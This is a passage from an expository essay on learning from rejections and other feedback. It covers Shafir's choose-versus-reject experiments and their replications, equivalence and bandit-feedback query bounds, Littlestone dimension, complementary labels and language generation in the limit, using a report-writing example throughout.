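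*Preference Elicitation and Query Learning* (Blum, Jackson and colleagues, 2004) compares this kind of goal with the goal in Angluin's work, where the learner has to find the whole rule. The setting is an auction in which people bid on bundles of items, and the auctioneer wants to divide the items so that their total value to the bidders is as high as possible. Asking what a bidder would pay for a bundle is the same as a membership query, and when every bundle is worth either one dollar or nothing, the answer is in effect yes or no. The researchers call equivalence queries, which test a whole rule, "quite unnatural" here.

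The best division can be obvious even when most of the bidders' preferences are unknown. In one of the paper's examples, a collector will pay $100 for a complete set but no more than $50 if any item is missing, and the other bidder will pay at most $50 for anything. The auctioneer should give the collector everything, because no other division can be worth more than $100, however the two bidders value the smaller bundles.

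A better type of question can also greatly reduce the number of questions needed. In a *demand query*, the auctioneer puts a price on each item and asks which bundle the bidder would buy. Suppose two bidders are dividing 20 items, and the first values each item separately, so that a bundle is worth the sum of its parts. The auctioneer can ask the first bidder for those 20 values, present them to the second bidder as prices, and ask what the second bidder would buy. Those 21 questions are enough to find the best division, even though the second bidder could assign a different value to each of the 1,048,575 possible bundles.

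Blum and colleagues also show that finding the best outcome can be hard even when the bidders' full preferences don't have to be identified. In an example they take from Angluin, the items are pairs of shoes, and a buyer is happy with any bundle that contains a complete pair, or with one secret bundle made up of a single shoe from each pair. With 20 pairs, finding the secret bundle takes over 500,000 value queries on average, because each wrong guess eliminates only itself. An auctioneer dividing the shoes between two such buyers can avoid most of those queries. But for other preferences of the same general form (lists of bundles, any one of which would satisfy the bidder), the number of queries still grows exponentially with the square root of the number of items, even when demand queries are allowed. So a producer can often skip identifying the preferences, but how many queries this saves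 depends on what the preferences are.

### Choosing one draft and rejecting the other

These methods assume that a person's answers all come from the same preferences, so if there are only two drafts, choosing the first should be equivalent to rejecting the second. In 1993, the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported experiments in which choosing one option was not equivalent to rejecting the other.

In the best-known of Shafir's experiments on choosing and rejecting, people imagined deciding which of two divorced parents should have sole custody of a child. Parent A was average or reasonable in every respect. Parent B had a very close relationship with the child and an above-average income, but travelled a lot for work and had minor health problems. When Shafir asked people which parent should get custody, 64% chose Parent B. When he asked others which parent to deny custody, 55% again chose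 Parent B. If denying one parent custody were equivalent to awarding it to the other, these figures would add up to about 100%, but they added up to 119%. Shafir proposed that people look for strengths when they choose and for weaknesses when they reject, and Parent B had more of both.

Replications of Shafir's study have had mixed results. Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021), in *Accentuation and compatibility*, gave all eight of his problems to 1,026 people online. Two problems about lotteries showed effects similar to his, two showed the opposite, and four showed no effect. The custody total was 101.8%. Many Labs 2, an earlier project involving many laboratories, found a small effect in the opposite direction on the custody problem. That finding is quoted in FORRT's *Choosing versus rejecting*, an entry in a catalogue of replications.

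Shafir and Cheek (2024), in *Choosing, rejecting, and closely replicating, 30 years later*, replied that the descriptions had changed in meaning. When they asked people to rate each description from −5 to 5, "average working hours", neutral in the original tests, scored 2.03, and "reasonable rapport with the child" scored 2.42. They then wrote two new versions with freshly tested descriptions, and the effect returned, with totals of 128% among 552 people and 119% among 564. In the first version, the bland parent got custody from 29% of the people asked to award it and 57% of those asked to deny it to one parent.

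If that carries over to reports, a producer that works by elimination will tend to produce bland drafts. But both new versions cover the same scenario, and another theory predicts that the effect can reverse. The psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed that people feel more need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to all the differences between options when choosing. Choosing therefore helps a mixed option if it is better overall and hurts it if it is worse. Chandrashekar and colleagues found support for this. In their voting problem, only 9.3% of people chose the candidate with the more extreme good and bad points, while 29.1% kept that candidate when asked whom to reject. The direction of the effect seems to depend on how attractive the drafts are, so a producer can't correct for the wording of its question with a fixed adjustment.

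Findings are more consistent for longer lists. In *Elimination and inclusion procedures in judgment* (1997), the psychologists Ilan Yaniv and Yaacov Schul asked people to narrow down a set of possible answers, either by picking the likely ones or by crossing out the unlikely ones. They report that people who crossed answers out kept significantly more of them, and that their sets were more accurate. Their *Acceptance and Elimination Procedures in Choice* (2000) found the same pattern with career options. The difference was greatest for middling options, which people were reluctant either to pick or to cross out. In *Inclusive and exclusive modes of thinking* (2002), respondents predicted before Israel's 1999 election either which parties would win seats or which would not. The paper reports that the gap was again larger for middling parties, and also larger among people who knew less about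 them.

The size of the gap is harder to establish. In *Liberal-conservative differences in inclusion-exclusion strategy choice* (Jasper and Ansted, 2008), 76 students narrowed down a list of 16 candidates for organ transplants. Those who crossed candidates out kept 8.40 on average, compared with 8.15 for those who picked ones to keep. But the students chose their own method, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

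Yaniv and Schul explain the results with two thresholds, a high one for including an option and a lower one for keeping it. A user would not pick an output that falls between the two, but would not reject it either. The outputs left standing may therefore include many that the user would never have asked for, which matters for a producer that learns from rejections. People in these experiments saw the whole list at once, which a chat user usually doesn't. Still, a user who sends a draft to the board is doing something more like picking it, while one who closes the chat without complaint has only not crossed it out.

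### Which feature was to blame

Even a well-considered "no" doesn't show what was wrong with the output. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards User Preference Alignment in LLM Recommendation via Explicit Context Feedback*, give the example of a user who keeps disliking horror films. A recommender that uses only the dislikes may drop the whole genre, even though the user's comments show that they dislike jump scares but like psychological horror.

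A single rejection of the manager's report is weak evidence about which feature was wrong. Suppose each of the three features independently has a 50% chance of being wrong, and the manager rejects any draft with a fault. Her rejection raises the chance that the length was wrong from 50% to four in seven, or 57%, and the same goes for the tone and the figures. With ten features, each chance rises from 50% to only 50.05%.

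If the producer already suspected one feature more than the others, it will blame that feature most after a rejection. Say it thought the length had a 50% chance of being wrong, and the tone and the figures 10% each. After a rejection, those probabilities rise to 84% for the length and 17% for each of the others. (They add up to more than 100% because a draft can have several faults.) Similarly, a producer that assumes people choose films by genre will take the dislikes as evidence about genre.

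More rejections don't help if the rejected outputs all share the same features. Ten rejected horror films with jump scares fit "no horror" and "no jump scares" equally well. To separate the two, the recommender has to offer a horror film without jump scares or a film from another genre that has them. A system that stops offering horror after the first few dislikes will never offer the horror film that could correct it.

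A rejection also doesn't show what the user wanted instead. The survey *Reinforcement Learning With Human Advice* (2021) makes this point about learning agents, whose feedback judges the action they took without telling them the best one. The survey adds that an agent can stop exploring once it tries the best action and gets a positive response. That is true if the agent knows the response was for the best action, but a reviewer with a threshold also approves actions that are merely good enough.

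### Turning a "no" into a probability

People often intend a "no" as a message. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) contrasted two ways of teaching with rewards and punishments. A teacher can use them as reinforcement, expecting the learner to seek rewards and avoid punishments, or as communication, expecting the learner to work out what the teacher means. Across three sets of experiments, people strongly favoured communication.

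A producer that tries to maximize its total reward can misread such a teacher. Suppose the manager praises each draft that is shorter than the last and says nothing when one gets longer. She wants short reports, but the producer could keep getting praise by alternately lengthening and shortening the same report forever.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) offers a general way to interpret such signals, treating each one as a choice from a set of options, including options the person never mentions. The learner first has to decide what the options were, and then what outcome each one stands for. It assumes that the person usually, but not always, picks the option with the better outcome. The probability of each option is proportional to exp(β × u), where u is the value of its outcome and β measures how reliably the person chooses.

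For rewards and punishments, the options are "yes" and "no". Jeon and colleagues cite evidence that people judge a robot's performance relative to what they expected. So "yes" stands for what the robot did, and "no" stands for what the person expected it to do. If x is the output and e is the one the user expected, then

P(no) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × (u(x) − u(e)))).

With β = 1, the manager rejects 88% of drafts that are two points worse than she expected, half of those that are as good as she expected, and 12% of those that are two points better. As β increases, her verdicts become more predictable, until she rejects everything below u(e) and accepts everything above it, as in the threshold model with her expectations as the threshold. When β is zero, she answers at random, and her verdicts provide no information.

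The producer can then update its beliefs with Bayes' rule, multiplying the probability of each possible utility function by the probability of the manager's answer under that function. Suppose it thinks there is an even chance that she wants short reports. If she does, a long draft is two points below what she expected; if she doesn't, it is two points above. When she rejects it, the probability that she wants short reports rises from 50% to 88%. A second, independent rejection of a long draft raises it to 98%. If she accepts the second draft instead, the probability returns to 50%. Because no utility function is ever ruled out completely, the producer can recover from an occasional mistaken verdict, but each verdict provides less information. The first verdict here provides 0.47 bits on average, compared with one bit for a perfectly reliable verdict.

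What the producer infers from a rejection depends heavily on what it takes the alternative to be. Jeon and colleagues also model a person who switches a robot off, where the alternative to letting it continue is that it stays where it is for the rest of the time. Suppose a draft is worth 7, the manager expected a 9, and having no report at all is worth 0. If "no" means "this is worse than I expected", she has an 88% chance of saying it under the model. If it means "I would rather have nothing", the chance is less than one in a thousand. A producer that interprets her "no" in the second way will conclude that a fairly good draft was terrible. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that a learner can get the set of options wrong, since it never observes them, and that a wrong model of the person can do more harm than good.

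They also suggest learning from the kind of feedback a person chooses to give. If someone switches a robot off when they could have corrected its path, that suggests switching it off was the better intervention. By the same logic, a bare "no" from a manager who could easily have typed "shorter" might mean that the draft is beyond repair. She might also have been in a hurry, and the producer would have to allow for that.

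The producer can also use the same model to decide what kind of feedback to ask for. For each kind, the producer can calculate how many bits to expect from the user's answer, then subtract something for the user's time. In simulated tests, Jeon and colleagues found that demonstrations were the most informative when the robot knew little about what the person wanted, and that comparisons became more useful later for fine-tuning. A manager who can't say what she wants may not be able to write an example report either, and the producer would then have to start with the less informative questions.

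## How many rejections it takes to identify a rule

The number of rejections a producer needs depends mostly on how much information the reviewer gives with each one. Rejections are especially informative in Angluin's equivalence queries, because a reviewer who rejects a complete rule also returns a counterexample, usually with the right output for that input.

Few people could check a complete rule on request, but a company that runs a chat assistant in effect asks its users to do this whenever it releases a new model. The model is the proposed rule, users try it on their own inputs, and an answer they report as wrong is a counterexample. Mark Braverman and colleagues had this cycle in mind when they returned to Angluin's learning model in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*.

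### One item in a hundred

Suppose the manager's budget has 100 cost items, and exactly one of them, a settlement with a former employee, belongs in a confidential appendix. There are 100 possible rules, one for each item. The producer proposes putting item 1 in the appendix. If that is wrong, the rule misplaces exactly two items, item 1 and the settlement.

If the manager points to the first mistake, the producer can eliminate only one of the 100 rules, whereas pointing to the second reveals the correct rule. A manager who always points to the less helpful mistake can force 99 rejections. If she tosses a coin to choose which mistake to mention, each rejection has a one-in-two chance of revealing the rule, so the producer needs only about two rejections on average, even with a million items.

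A manager who notices when an item doesn't belong in the appendix, but never notices when one is missing, behaves like the unhelpful reviewer even without being hostile.

The producer could get around her by proposing an empty appendix. This rule is known to be wrong, but its only mistake is the missing settlement, so one rejection reveals the answer. Angluin describes a general version of this method, in which the producer proposes, for each input, the output that most of the remaining rules would give. Any counterexample then eliminates at least half of those rules, so identifying one rule among 100 takes at most six rejections.

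A majority vote can produce something that isn't a possible rule. Braverman and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants three departments ranked, where the rankings still possible are A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Two of the three put A above B, two put B above C, and two put C above A, so the majority preferences form a cycle and can't be a ranking. Braverman and colleagues therefore allow the producer to propose only rules from the original set. This also fits how companies usually update their models, by changing the parameters within a fixed architecture.

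Angluin also considers a harder case, the *restricted* equivalence query, in which the reviewer says yes or no but gives no counterexample. Coin tosses no longer help. Finding the settlement takes 99 rejections in the worst case and about 50 on average if the producer tries the items in random order.

The gap can be just as wide for more ordinary rules. Suppose drafts have ten yes/no features, each of which the manager may require, forbid or not care about, which makes 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible rules. Angluin's method for rules of this kind starts by proposing a rule that demands both settings of every feature, so no draft can pass. The manager's counterexample has to be a draft she would accept, and the producer drops the ten demands that this draft fails to meet. Each later counterexample is another acceptable draft that the rule wrongly excludes, and it lets the producer drop at least one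 more demand. The producer needs at most 11 rejections. Angluin proved that without counterexamples the producer can need at least 1,023. The saving depends entirely on the manager supplying acceptable drafts, which she can't do if she can only say "not that".

### Measuring a set of rules by its mistakes

The *Littlestone dimension*, which the computer scientist Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, is a better measure of difficulty than the number of rules, since with a coin-tossing reviewer a million items are as easy as 100. Its definition uses a *mistake tree*. Each branching point is an input, the two branches below it are two different outputs, and every path from top to bottom must match at least one rule in the set. The dimension, d, is the number of branching points on each path in the deepest such tree whose paths all have the same length.

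Suppose the manager wants a long report if overspending reaches a threshold, which could be 1%, 2%, 3% or 4%, and a short report otherwise. The tree starts with a quarter in which overspending was 2%.

| Right output at 2% | Next input | Right output there | Threshold that fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 1% | Long | 1% |
| Long | 1% | Short | 2% |
| Short | 3% | Long | 3% |
| Short | 3% | Short | 4% |

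Each path has two branching points, and a deeper tree would need at least eight rules, so d = 2. An opponent who has not settled on a threshold can use the tree to force two mistakes. The opponent presents the 2% quarter, calls the producer's output wrong whatever it is, follows the branch for the other output, and repeats this at the next branching point. With a tree of depth d, the opponent can force d mistakes this way. A producer makes at most d mistakes if it always chooses the output whose surviving rules have the largest dimension.

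The dimension is never larger than the base-2 logarithm of the number of rules. With 1,024 possible thresholds, it is 10. For the confidential item, it is 1, because once an item's right output is "appendix", only one rule is left and that branch can't divide again. The forty quarterly reports, which could be short or long in any pattern, have 2⁴⁰ possible rules and the maximum dimension of 40, because knowing the right length for one quarter doesn't help predict the others.

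### Why an even-handed reviewer shrinks the candidate set

Braverman and colleagues replace the unhelpful reviewer with a *symmetric* one. A reviewer is symmetric if swapping the proposed rule and the right rule would not change which counterexample she gives or, if she picks at random, her chance of picking each one.

Suppose the producer proposes item 7 for the appendix and the right answer is item 30. The coin-tossing reviewer is equally likely to mention either item, and still would be if the proposal and the answer were swapped. A manager who reads the budget from the top and stops at the first mistake is also symmetric, because she mentions item 7 both times. The manager who only notices what doesn't belong is not symmetric, because she mentions item 7 in the original case and item 30 after the swap.

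The argument begins with any two candidate rules that give different outputs for some input. The candidates that agree with the first rule on that input and those that agree with the second form separate groups, so at most one group can hold more than half of the candidate set. Suppose the first rule is the proposal, the second is the right answer, and this input is the counterexample. The producer then keeps only the group that agrees with the second rule. If that group holds more than half of the candidates, the rejection is disappointing, but the same counterexample would have eliminated at least half if the two rules were swapped. A symmetric reviewer is equally likely to give the counterexample in either order, so the chances of disappointment in the two orders add up to at most 1.

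The rest of the argument treats each round as a game. The producer picks a proposal, an opponent picks the right rule, and the producer loses if the rejection is disappointing. If the producer knew how likely the opponent was to pick each rule, it could pick its own proposal with the same probabilities. Every pair of rules would then be equally likely to come up in either order, and the producer would lose at most half the time. John von Neumann's *minimax theorem* says that in a finite game the producer can do as well without knowing the opponent's probabilities, as long as it randomizes its proposals in the right proportions. So whatever the right rule is, each rejection at least halves the candidate set with probability at least one half. Six halvings are enough for 100 rules, so the producer needs at most 12 rejections on average.

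Angluin and Dohrn (2017) proved in *The Power of Random Counterexamples* that, when counterexamples are drawn at random, their method identifies one of n rules with an average of at most log₂ n proposals. For 100 rules, this bound is about 6.6 proposals.

The same argument works with the Littlestone dimension in place of the number of candidates. The two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing the disputed input above their two trees would then make a tree of depth d + 1. Each round therefore lowers the dimension by at least one with probability at least one half. Each step down takes at most two rounds on average, and the final proposal takes one more, so the average total is at most 2d + 1 proposals.

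That bound is 3 for the confidential item, 21 for the 1,024 thresholds and 81 for the forty quarters. Chase, Freitag and Reyzin (2023), in *Applications of Littlestone dimension to query learning and to compression*, had found nearly the same bound for random counterexamples. Braverman and colleagues also show that no method could do much better in general. For any set of rules, they construct a symmetric reviewer with whom every producer needs at least d/2 proposals on average.

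### When the user only says "wrong"

These bounds all assume that each counterexample comes with the right output. But users often reject an output without supplying the right one. Computer scientists call this *bandit feedback*, after the slot machine, or "one-armed bandit", because gamblers see only the result of the lever they pulled.

If only two outputs are possible, rejecting one is as informative as giving the right answer, because "not short" means "long". With k possible outputs, Braverman and colleagues prove that a producer facing a symmetric reviewer needs at most on the order of d × k × log k rounds, and that for some sets of rules it can't do better. For a set of rules with d = 10 and k = 1,000, d × k × ln k is about 69,000, so it could take something like 69,000 proposals if users only flag wrong answers, compared with at most 21 if they supply the right ones. The formula leaves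 out a constant, which is around 100 in the proof, so it is more useful for showing how the number of proposals grows than for predicting it.

Each of the hardest known rules consists of d hidden numbers from 0 to k − 1, where k is prime. An input gives a weight for each number, and the right output is the remainder when the weighted sum is divided by k. With ten hidden numbers and about 1,000 possible outputs, identifying the rule takes about 100 bits. Rejecting an output that had a one in 1,000 chance of being right provides about 0.00144 bits, so it takes about 69,000 rejections to get 100 bits. Each rejection also tends to concern a new input, so the producer can't work through the outputs for one input until only the right one is left. Other sets of rules may need far fewer rejections, and how to calculate the number for any given set is still an open question.

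Researchers had already spent two decades on a related setting, where inputs arrive one at a time, the producer gives an output for each, and the aim is to limit its mistakes in the worst case. They studied how many more mistakes the producer makes when it hears only "right" or "wrong" instead of the right output. *Structural Results About On-Line Learning Models with and Without Queries* (Auer and Long, 1999) gave the first general bound, showing that this weaker feedback multiplies the number of mistakes by at most the order of k × log k, where k is the number of possible outputs.

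Daniely and Halbertal (2013), in *The price of bandit information in multiclass online classification*, gave an explicit bound of 4 × k × log k × d mistakes. Their example was an advertiser who picks an advert for each website visitor and sees only whether the visitor clicks. Philip Long argued in *New bounds on the price of bandit feedback* (2017) that a factor of about k × ln k is the best possible for producers that don't randomize. In *A note on the price of bandit feedback for mistake-bounded online learning* (2021), Jesse Geneson found and repaired an error in Long's proof.

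Filmus, Hanneke and colleagues (2024) proved in *Bandit-Feedback Online Multiclass Classification* that if a producer randomizes its outputs, the number of rejections grows by a factor of only about k, without the logarithm. In Braverman's model the logarithm remains even for producers that randomize. The likely reason for the difference is that the producer in the bandit-feedback setting is also told when it is right. If 1,000 outputs are equally likely and each attempt concerns a new input, a correct guess comes on average once in 1,000 attempts and provides about ten bits, while the 999 rejections provide about 1.4 bits in total. A company that records complaints and ignores signs of satisfaction could be discarding most of what its users reveal.

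When the output is free text, k only has to count the outputs that the candidate rules disagree about for a given input. If reports come in eight kinds and any wording within a kind will do, then k is 8. A bound proportional to the number of possible strings would be useless, because a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰⁰ strings of 200 words.

The number of candidate rules also limits the number of rejections, because each rejection eliminates at least the rule that the producer proposed. *The Real Price of Bandit Information in Multiclass Classification* (Erez et al., 2024) shows a similar effect when no rule is perfect. With many possible outputs and a moderate number of rules, the number of rules can determine how many more mistakes the producer makes than the best rule would.

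For free text, then, the possibilities have to be mostly narrowed down before the first rejection. A language model that starts with thirty plausible readings of a request can find the right one in at most 29 rejections, provided it is among the thirty. A producer that considers every possible text will make no real progress by elimination, and it also gains the most when users explain what was wrong.

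### Learning from "not this class"

Rejections alone can be enough to identify a rule if they are spread over many similar inputs. In *Learning from Complementary Labels*, Ishida, Niu and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on images that each came with only a *complementary label*, which names one class the image does not belong to.

The method relies on the labeller naming each wrong class equally often. Suppose there are K classes, and an image has probability p of belonging to a particular one. If the labeller picks at random among the K − 1 wrong classes, the chance that she names this class is (1 − p)/(K − 1). The right class is therefore the one she never names. For example, an image of a handwritten three never gets the label "not 3" and gets each of the other nine labels a ninth of the time.

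One label gives little information about an image, but a classifier treats similar images alike and so combines their labels. Ishida and colleagues proved that the classifier's expected error approaches the lowest that its type of model can reach. The remaining gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of labels, which is the same rate as with ordinary labels. However, the bound on the gap also grows at least as fast as K(K − 1), where K is the number of classes. In their experiments, which used 500 training images per digit and simple linear classifiers, one version of the method was right 95.2% of the time with three digits and 57.2% with ten. Guessing among ten digits would be right 10% of the time. *Learning with Multiple Complementary Labels* (Feng, Kaneko and colleagues, 2019) later extended the approach to labellers who rule out several classes for the same image.

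Ishida and colleagues suggest collecting these labels by choosing a class at random and asking a crowdworker whether the image belongs to it. A "no" is then equally likely to concern any of the wrong classes. If a producer shows people its best guesses instead, the rejections are no longer spread evenly. If it never suggests "3", nobody rejects "3", and the method will wrongly count the missing rejections as evidence that the image is a 3. The producer would have to correct for which guesses it showed.

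### What the counts assume

The bounds for equivalence queries apply only when every verdict is true. Filmus and colleagues also showed that when even the best rule contradicts r of the verdicts, the number of mistakes a randomizing producer makes grows like k × (d + r), where k is the number of possible outputs. With 1,000 possible outputs, each false verdict can therefore add on the order of a thousand mistakes.

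When users supply the right outputs, Braverman's bound also requires the right rule to fit every answer so far, though the rule can otherwise change from round to round. The same bound therefore applies whether a manager knows what she wants from the start or decides as she reads, but it isn't guaranteed if she changes her mind about a case she has already judged.

Another assumption is that the producer knows how the reviewer picks counterexamples, which it needs to know to calculate the odds in each round's game. A company doesn't know exactly which mistakes its users will bother to report. Braverman and colleagues leave open how well a producer could do with only a sample of the inputs users try. Even a producer with full knowledge would have to consider every pair of candidate rules, which is impractical for a large set.

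The set of rules has to be finite too. Suppose the budget has infinitely many items, exactly one of which is confidential, and the reviewer randomly chooses which of the two mistakes to mention, giving item n a weight of 1/2ⁿ. The dimension is still 1 and the reviewer is still symmetric. But if the producer proposes item 3 and the confidential item is item 20, the reviewer mentions item 3 over 99.999% of the time. A producer that tries the items in order will eventually reach the confidential one, but no single limit on the average number of rejections holds for every case, because the confidential item can always be further down the list.

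The producer can do better if it has some idea of which rules are likely. Chase and colleagues showed that if the right rule is drawn from a known probability distribution, the average number of proposals is again roughly proportional to d, even for an infinite list of rules. Their method first searches a finite set of rules that contains most of the probability and widens the search only if that fails.

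These bounds apply to how long the reviewer takes to accept a rule. In Braverman's model, she may accept one that is good enough for her before the producer has identified the right one. For example, a manager who checks only the coming year of a forty-quarter plan will accept any plan that gets those four quarters right.

Angluin substitutes tests on randomly drawn cases for a verdict on the whole rule, which gives acceptance a more definite meaning. If the producer wants to be 95% sure that its final rule is wrong in less than 5% of cases, the manager has to approve 74 outputs in a row to accept the first proposed rule, and 199 to accept the tenth.

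## Producing acceptable outputs without knowing the rule

A producer does not always need to identify the rule. When the manager was indifferent to some features of her report, accepting one draft left eight possible rules, but that draft was acceptable under all of them. Li, Raman and Tewari (2024), in *Generation through the lens of learning theory*, call the outputs that are acceptable under every remaining rule the *closure*. Any output in the closure is acceptable to the user, as long as the right rule is among the candidates. But the closure may be too small to supply a user who keeps asking for new outputs.

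### Naming a rule and producing from it

*Language Generation in the Limit* (Kleinberg and Mullainathan, 2024) starts from a game that Mark Gold described in 1967. An opponent secretly picks a rule from a list that the learner also has. The opponent then shows the learner acceptable outputs one at a time, in any order, so that every acceptable output eventually appears. After each one, the learner guesses the rule. It is never told whether a guess is right, and it never sees an unacceptable output. The learner achieves *identification in the limit* if, from some point on, its guesses are always right.

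Suppose the list has only two rules, "short reports" and "reports of any length". A learner that guesses "short reports" until it sees a long one will eventually settle on the correct rule. But no fixed number of examples is enough to guarantee this, because the opponent can show that many short reports before the first long one.

Identification can be impossible with a longer list. Gold proved that it is impossible whenever the list includes every finite set of outputs and at least one infinite set. *Why Code, Why Now* (Zhao, 2026) places this result at the start of this line of research. Few lists allow identification, and Angluin worked out exactly which ones do in 1980.

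Kleinberg and Mullainathan changed the learner's task from naming the rule to producing an acceptable output that the opponent has not yet shown. The learner achieves *generation in the limit* if it always succeeds from some point on. They proved that this is possible for every *countable* list of rules (one whose rules we can number 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends), as long as each rule allows infinitely many outputs.

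Accepted examples never eliminate a rule that is too broad. If the right rule is "short reports", every example also fits "reports of any length". The method therefore favours narrow rules. At step t, the learner takes the first t rules on the list and drops those that conflict with the examples. It then keeps a remaining rule only if it is at least as narrow as every earlier rule that fits the examples. The last rule kept is therefore at least as narrow as the others kept, and the learner produces outputs that fit it.

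After a finite time, every rule listed before the right one has either been eliminated or is at least as broad as the right one, so the right rule joins the chain permanently. The final rule in the chain is then the right rule or a narrower one, so all its outputs are acceptable.

### Learning from rejections alone

These results concern accepted examples, but a learner that sees only rejections faces the same problem with acceptances and rejections swapped. Suppose a user wants either exactly the even numbers or every positive whole number outside some finite, non-empty set. The opponent eventually shows the learner every number the user rejects, with repeats if necessary. The rejected numbers could be any non-empty finite set or the infinite set of odd numbers, so Gold's argument applies and no learner can identify the rule in every case.

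Suppose the opponent rejects 1 over and over until the learner guesses "everything except 1". A successful learner has to make this guess eventually, because it might be right. The opponent then rejects 3 until the guess changes to "everything except 1 and 3", then moves on to 5, and so on. If the learner ever stops changing its guess, the opponent keeps rejecting the same number, and the guess is wrong. If the learner keeps changing its guess, the opponent rejects every odd number. The right rule is then "even numbers", and the learner has made infinitely many wrong guesses.

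Producing acceptable numbers is much easier, since the learner can output 2, 4, 6 and so on. If the user wants even numbers, the learner is right every time. If she wants everything except a finite set, it is wrong only on the even numbers in that set, and always right after the largest of them.

The learner succeeds here without using the rejections. Bai, Panigrahi and Zhang (2025), in *Language Generation in the Limit* (a later paper with the same main title), proved that a learner can do this for a countable list of rules exactly when every finite selection of those rules has infinitely many outputs in common. The list here meets this condition because the even numbers and any finite selection of the "everything except" rules share infinitely many outputs.

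Rejections become useful when the candidate rules have less in common. If the user wants either only even numbers or only odd ones, one rejection shows which. More generally, suppose the user judges every output the producer offers. The producer can work down its list of candidate rules, always offering a new output from the first rule that no rejection has contradicted. Each rejection eliminates at least the rule the producer was using. If the right rule is number 40 on the list, the user will reject at most 39 outputs, however long the process runs.

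This method is simpler than the one for accepted examples because rejections can eliminate rules that are too broad. They can't eliminate a rule that is merely too narrow, but a producer that follows such a rule still produces only acceptable outputs.

### What the producer never offers

A producer that outputs only even numbers will satisfy a user who would accept anything except 7, but it will never offer her a 9. Her rejections can't correct this, because she can only reject what she sees. Similarly, a producer whose short, plain reports always pass may never try the format that would have suited the board best.

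Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method has the same weakness, since its outputs may come from ever narrower parts of what is acceptable. They compare this to *mode collapse*, in which a generative model produces only a few varieties of output. *On the Limits of Language Generation* (Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas, 2024) gives the extreme case of a model that is never wrong but hardly useful, because it only outputs "I am a language model".

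Kalavasis and colleagues asked whether a learner that sees only accepted examples can eventually produce everything acceptable and nothing else. They proved that this is impossible for any list that doesn't allow identification. The proof applies when a computer can determine whether the learner could produce a given output, as it can for models that write one word or word fragment at a time. It is still impossible if the learner may miss a finite number of outputs, provided that its range of outputs must eventually stop changing. They report, however, that Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei later designed a method that eventually makes no mistakes and still covers a non-trivial fraction of what is acceptable.

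Coverage matters more for some tasks than for others. Someone who needs one report can do without it, but someone who asks for twenty possible product names wants variety.

### Why acceptances help

Someone checking a language model may want to know whether it can output anything false. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Karbasi, Sous and colleagues, 2025) proves that answering that question is as hard as identification if the checker sees only true statements. Suppose either every whole number is acceptable or all but one are, and the model can output any number. However many acceptable numbers the checker has seen, a number it hasn't seen might be the exception or might appear later.

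If the checker also sees false statements labelled as false, the task becomes possible for every countable list. The checker reports a problem when it finds that the model can output a statement labelled false. If the model can output any false statement, the checker will eventually find one.

The method does not use the statements labelled true, which can expose a rule that allows too little, just as rejections can expose one that allows too much. Every wrong rule makes at least one of these errors, so a learner that eventually gets a truthful verdict on every possible output can eliminate any wrong rule. Gold had already shown that these verdicts make identification possible for every countable list, and Kalavasis and colleagues point out that full coverage is then possible too.

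Bai and colleagues proved that identification is also possible when the learner sees accepted examples and can ask about one output at a time. Their learner asks about 1, 2, 3 and so on, and after each answer names the first rule on its list that fits all the examples and answers so far. Any wrong rule earlier on the list differs from the right one about some number, so it no longer fits once the learner has asked about that number.

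In the even-numbers example, the list could start with "even numbers", followed by the other rules in order of their largest exception. Every rule gets a place on the list because only finitely many share the same largest exception. If the user wants everything except 7, she eliminates "even numbers" as soon as she accepts 1. Her only rejection could not have eliminated it, because "even numbers" also excludes 7. Once she has accepted 1 to 6 and rejected 7, the first rule that fits is "everything except 7", and the learner's guess stays correct from then on.

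This takes an unlimited supply of answers. Bai and colleagues also proved that a fixed number of questions doesn't expand what a learner with accepted examples can generate, because the learner can work out the answers itself. It assumes each answer is no until the output in question appears among the examples. Every acceptable output eventually appears, so all its assumptions are correct from some point on. Unlimited questions do help with some uncountable collections of rules. For some collections, a single unacceptable output among the examples makes generation impossible.

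Even a few answers about whether an output is allowed can greatly reduce the number of examples a learner needs. Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *On the Sample Complexity of Language Generation in the Limit*, studied finite lists of possible rules and calculated how many accepted examples guarantee that the learner makes no further mistakes. Their learner picks two remaining rules and asks about an output that only one of them allows, so each answer eliminates at least one rule. For ten rules, each a five-state machine that reads strings in a two-letter alphabet and never returns to a state it has left, their upper bound is about 2.2 trillion examples with no questions and 2.1 million with five.

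Butoi and Cotterell also constructed lists of possible rules for which questions barely help. Suppose a report is a sequence of sections drawn from ten types. Each of ten possible rules requires nine of the types to appear exactly once and lets the tenth appear any number of times. The 3,628,800 reports in which every type appears exactly once fit all ten rules, so an opponent can show the learner all of them without revealing which type can repeat.

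In the worst case, each question eliminates only one rule. After eight questions, two rules remain, and their closure still contains only those 3,628,800 reports. If the opponent has shown them all, the learner has no safe output left. A ninth question leaves one rule, and the learner then needs no examples.

### What a run of acceptances proves

A producer can stop making mistakes for good without being able to tell that it has. In *Query Feedback and Teaching for Stable and Certifiable Language Generation*, Mansouri, Pour and colleagues (2026) study when a producer can *certify* its outputs, meaning that they would be acceptable under every rule that still fits the evidence. They proved that for some lists, a producer can identify the rule from accepted examples but can't certify its outputs, even if it can ask unlimited questions and gets truthful answers.

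The even-numbers example doesn't allow certification either. Whatever verdicts the user has given, any new number the producer picks could be wrong, because her rule could be "everything except that number and the ones I have rejected". Zhao puts program testing in the same category, because tests can show that a program is wrong but never that it is right.

A run of acceptances can still show that rejections are rare. Suppose the user would reject a fraction p of the producer's outputs, and she judges n of them, chosen independently at random. The chance that she accepts all n is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is about 3/n when n is large, because ln 0.05 is about −3.

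If a user accepts 100 outputs in a row, we can be 95% confident that she would reject less than about 3% of the producer's outputs, because a producer with a higher rejection rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing all 100. The rate could still be 1%, since a producer with that rate has a 37% chance of passing. Lowering the bound to 0.1% would take about 3,000 acceptances in a row.

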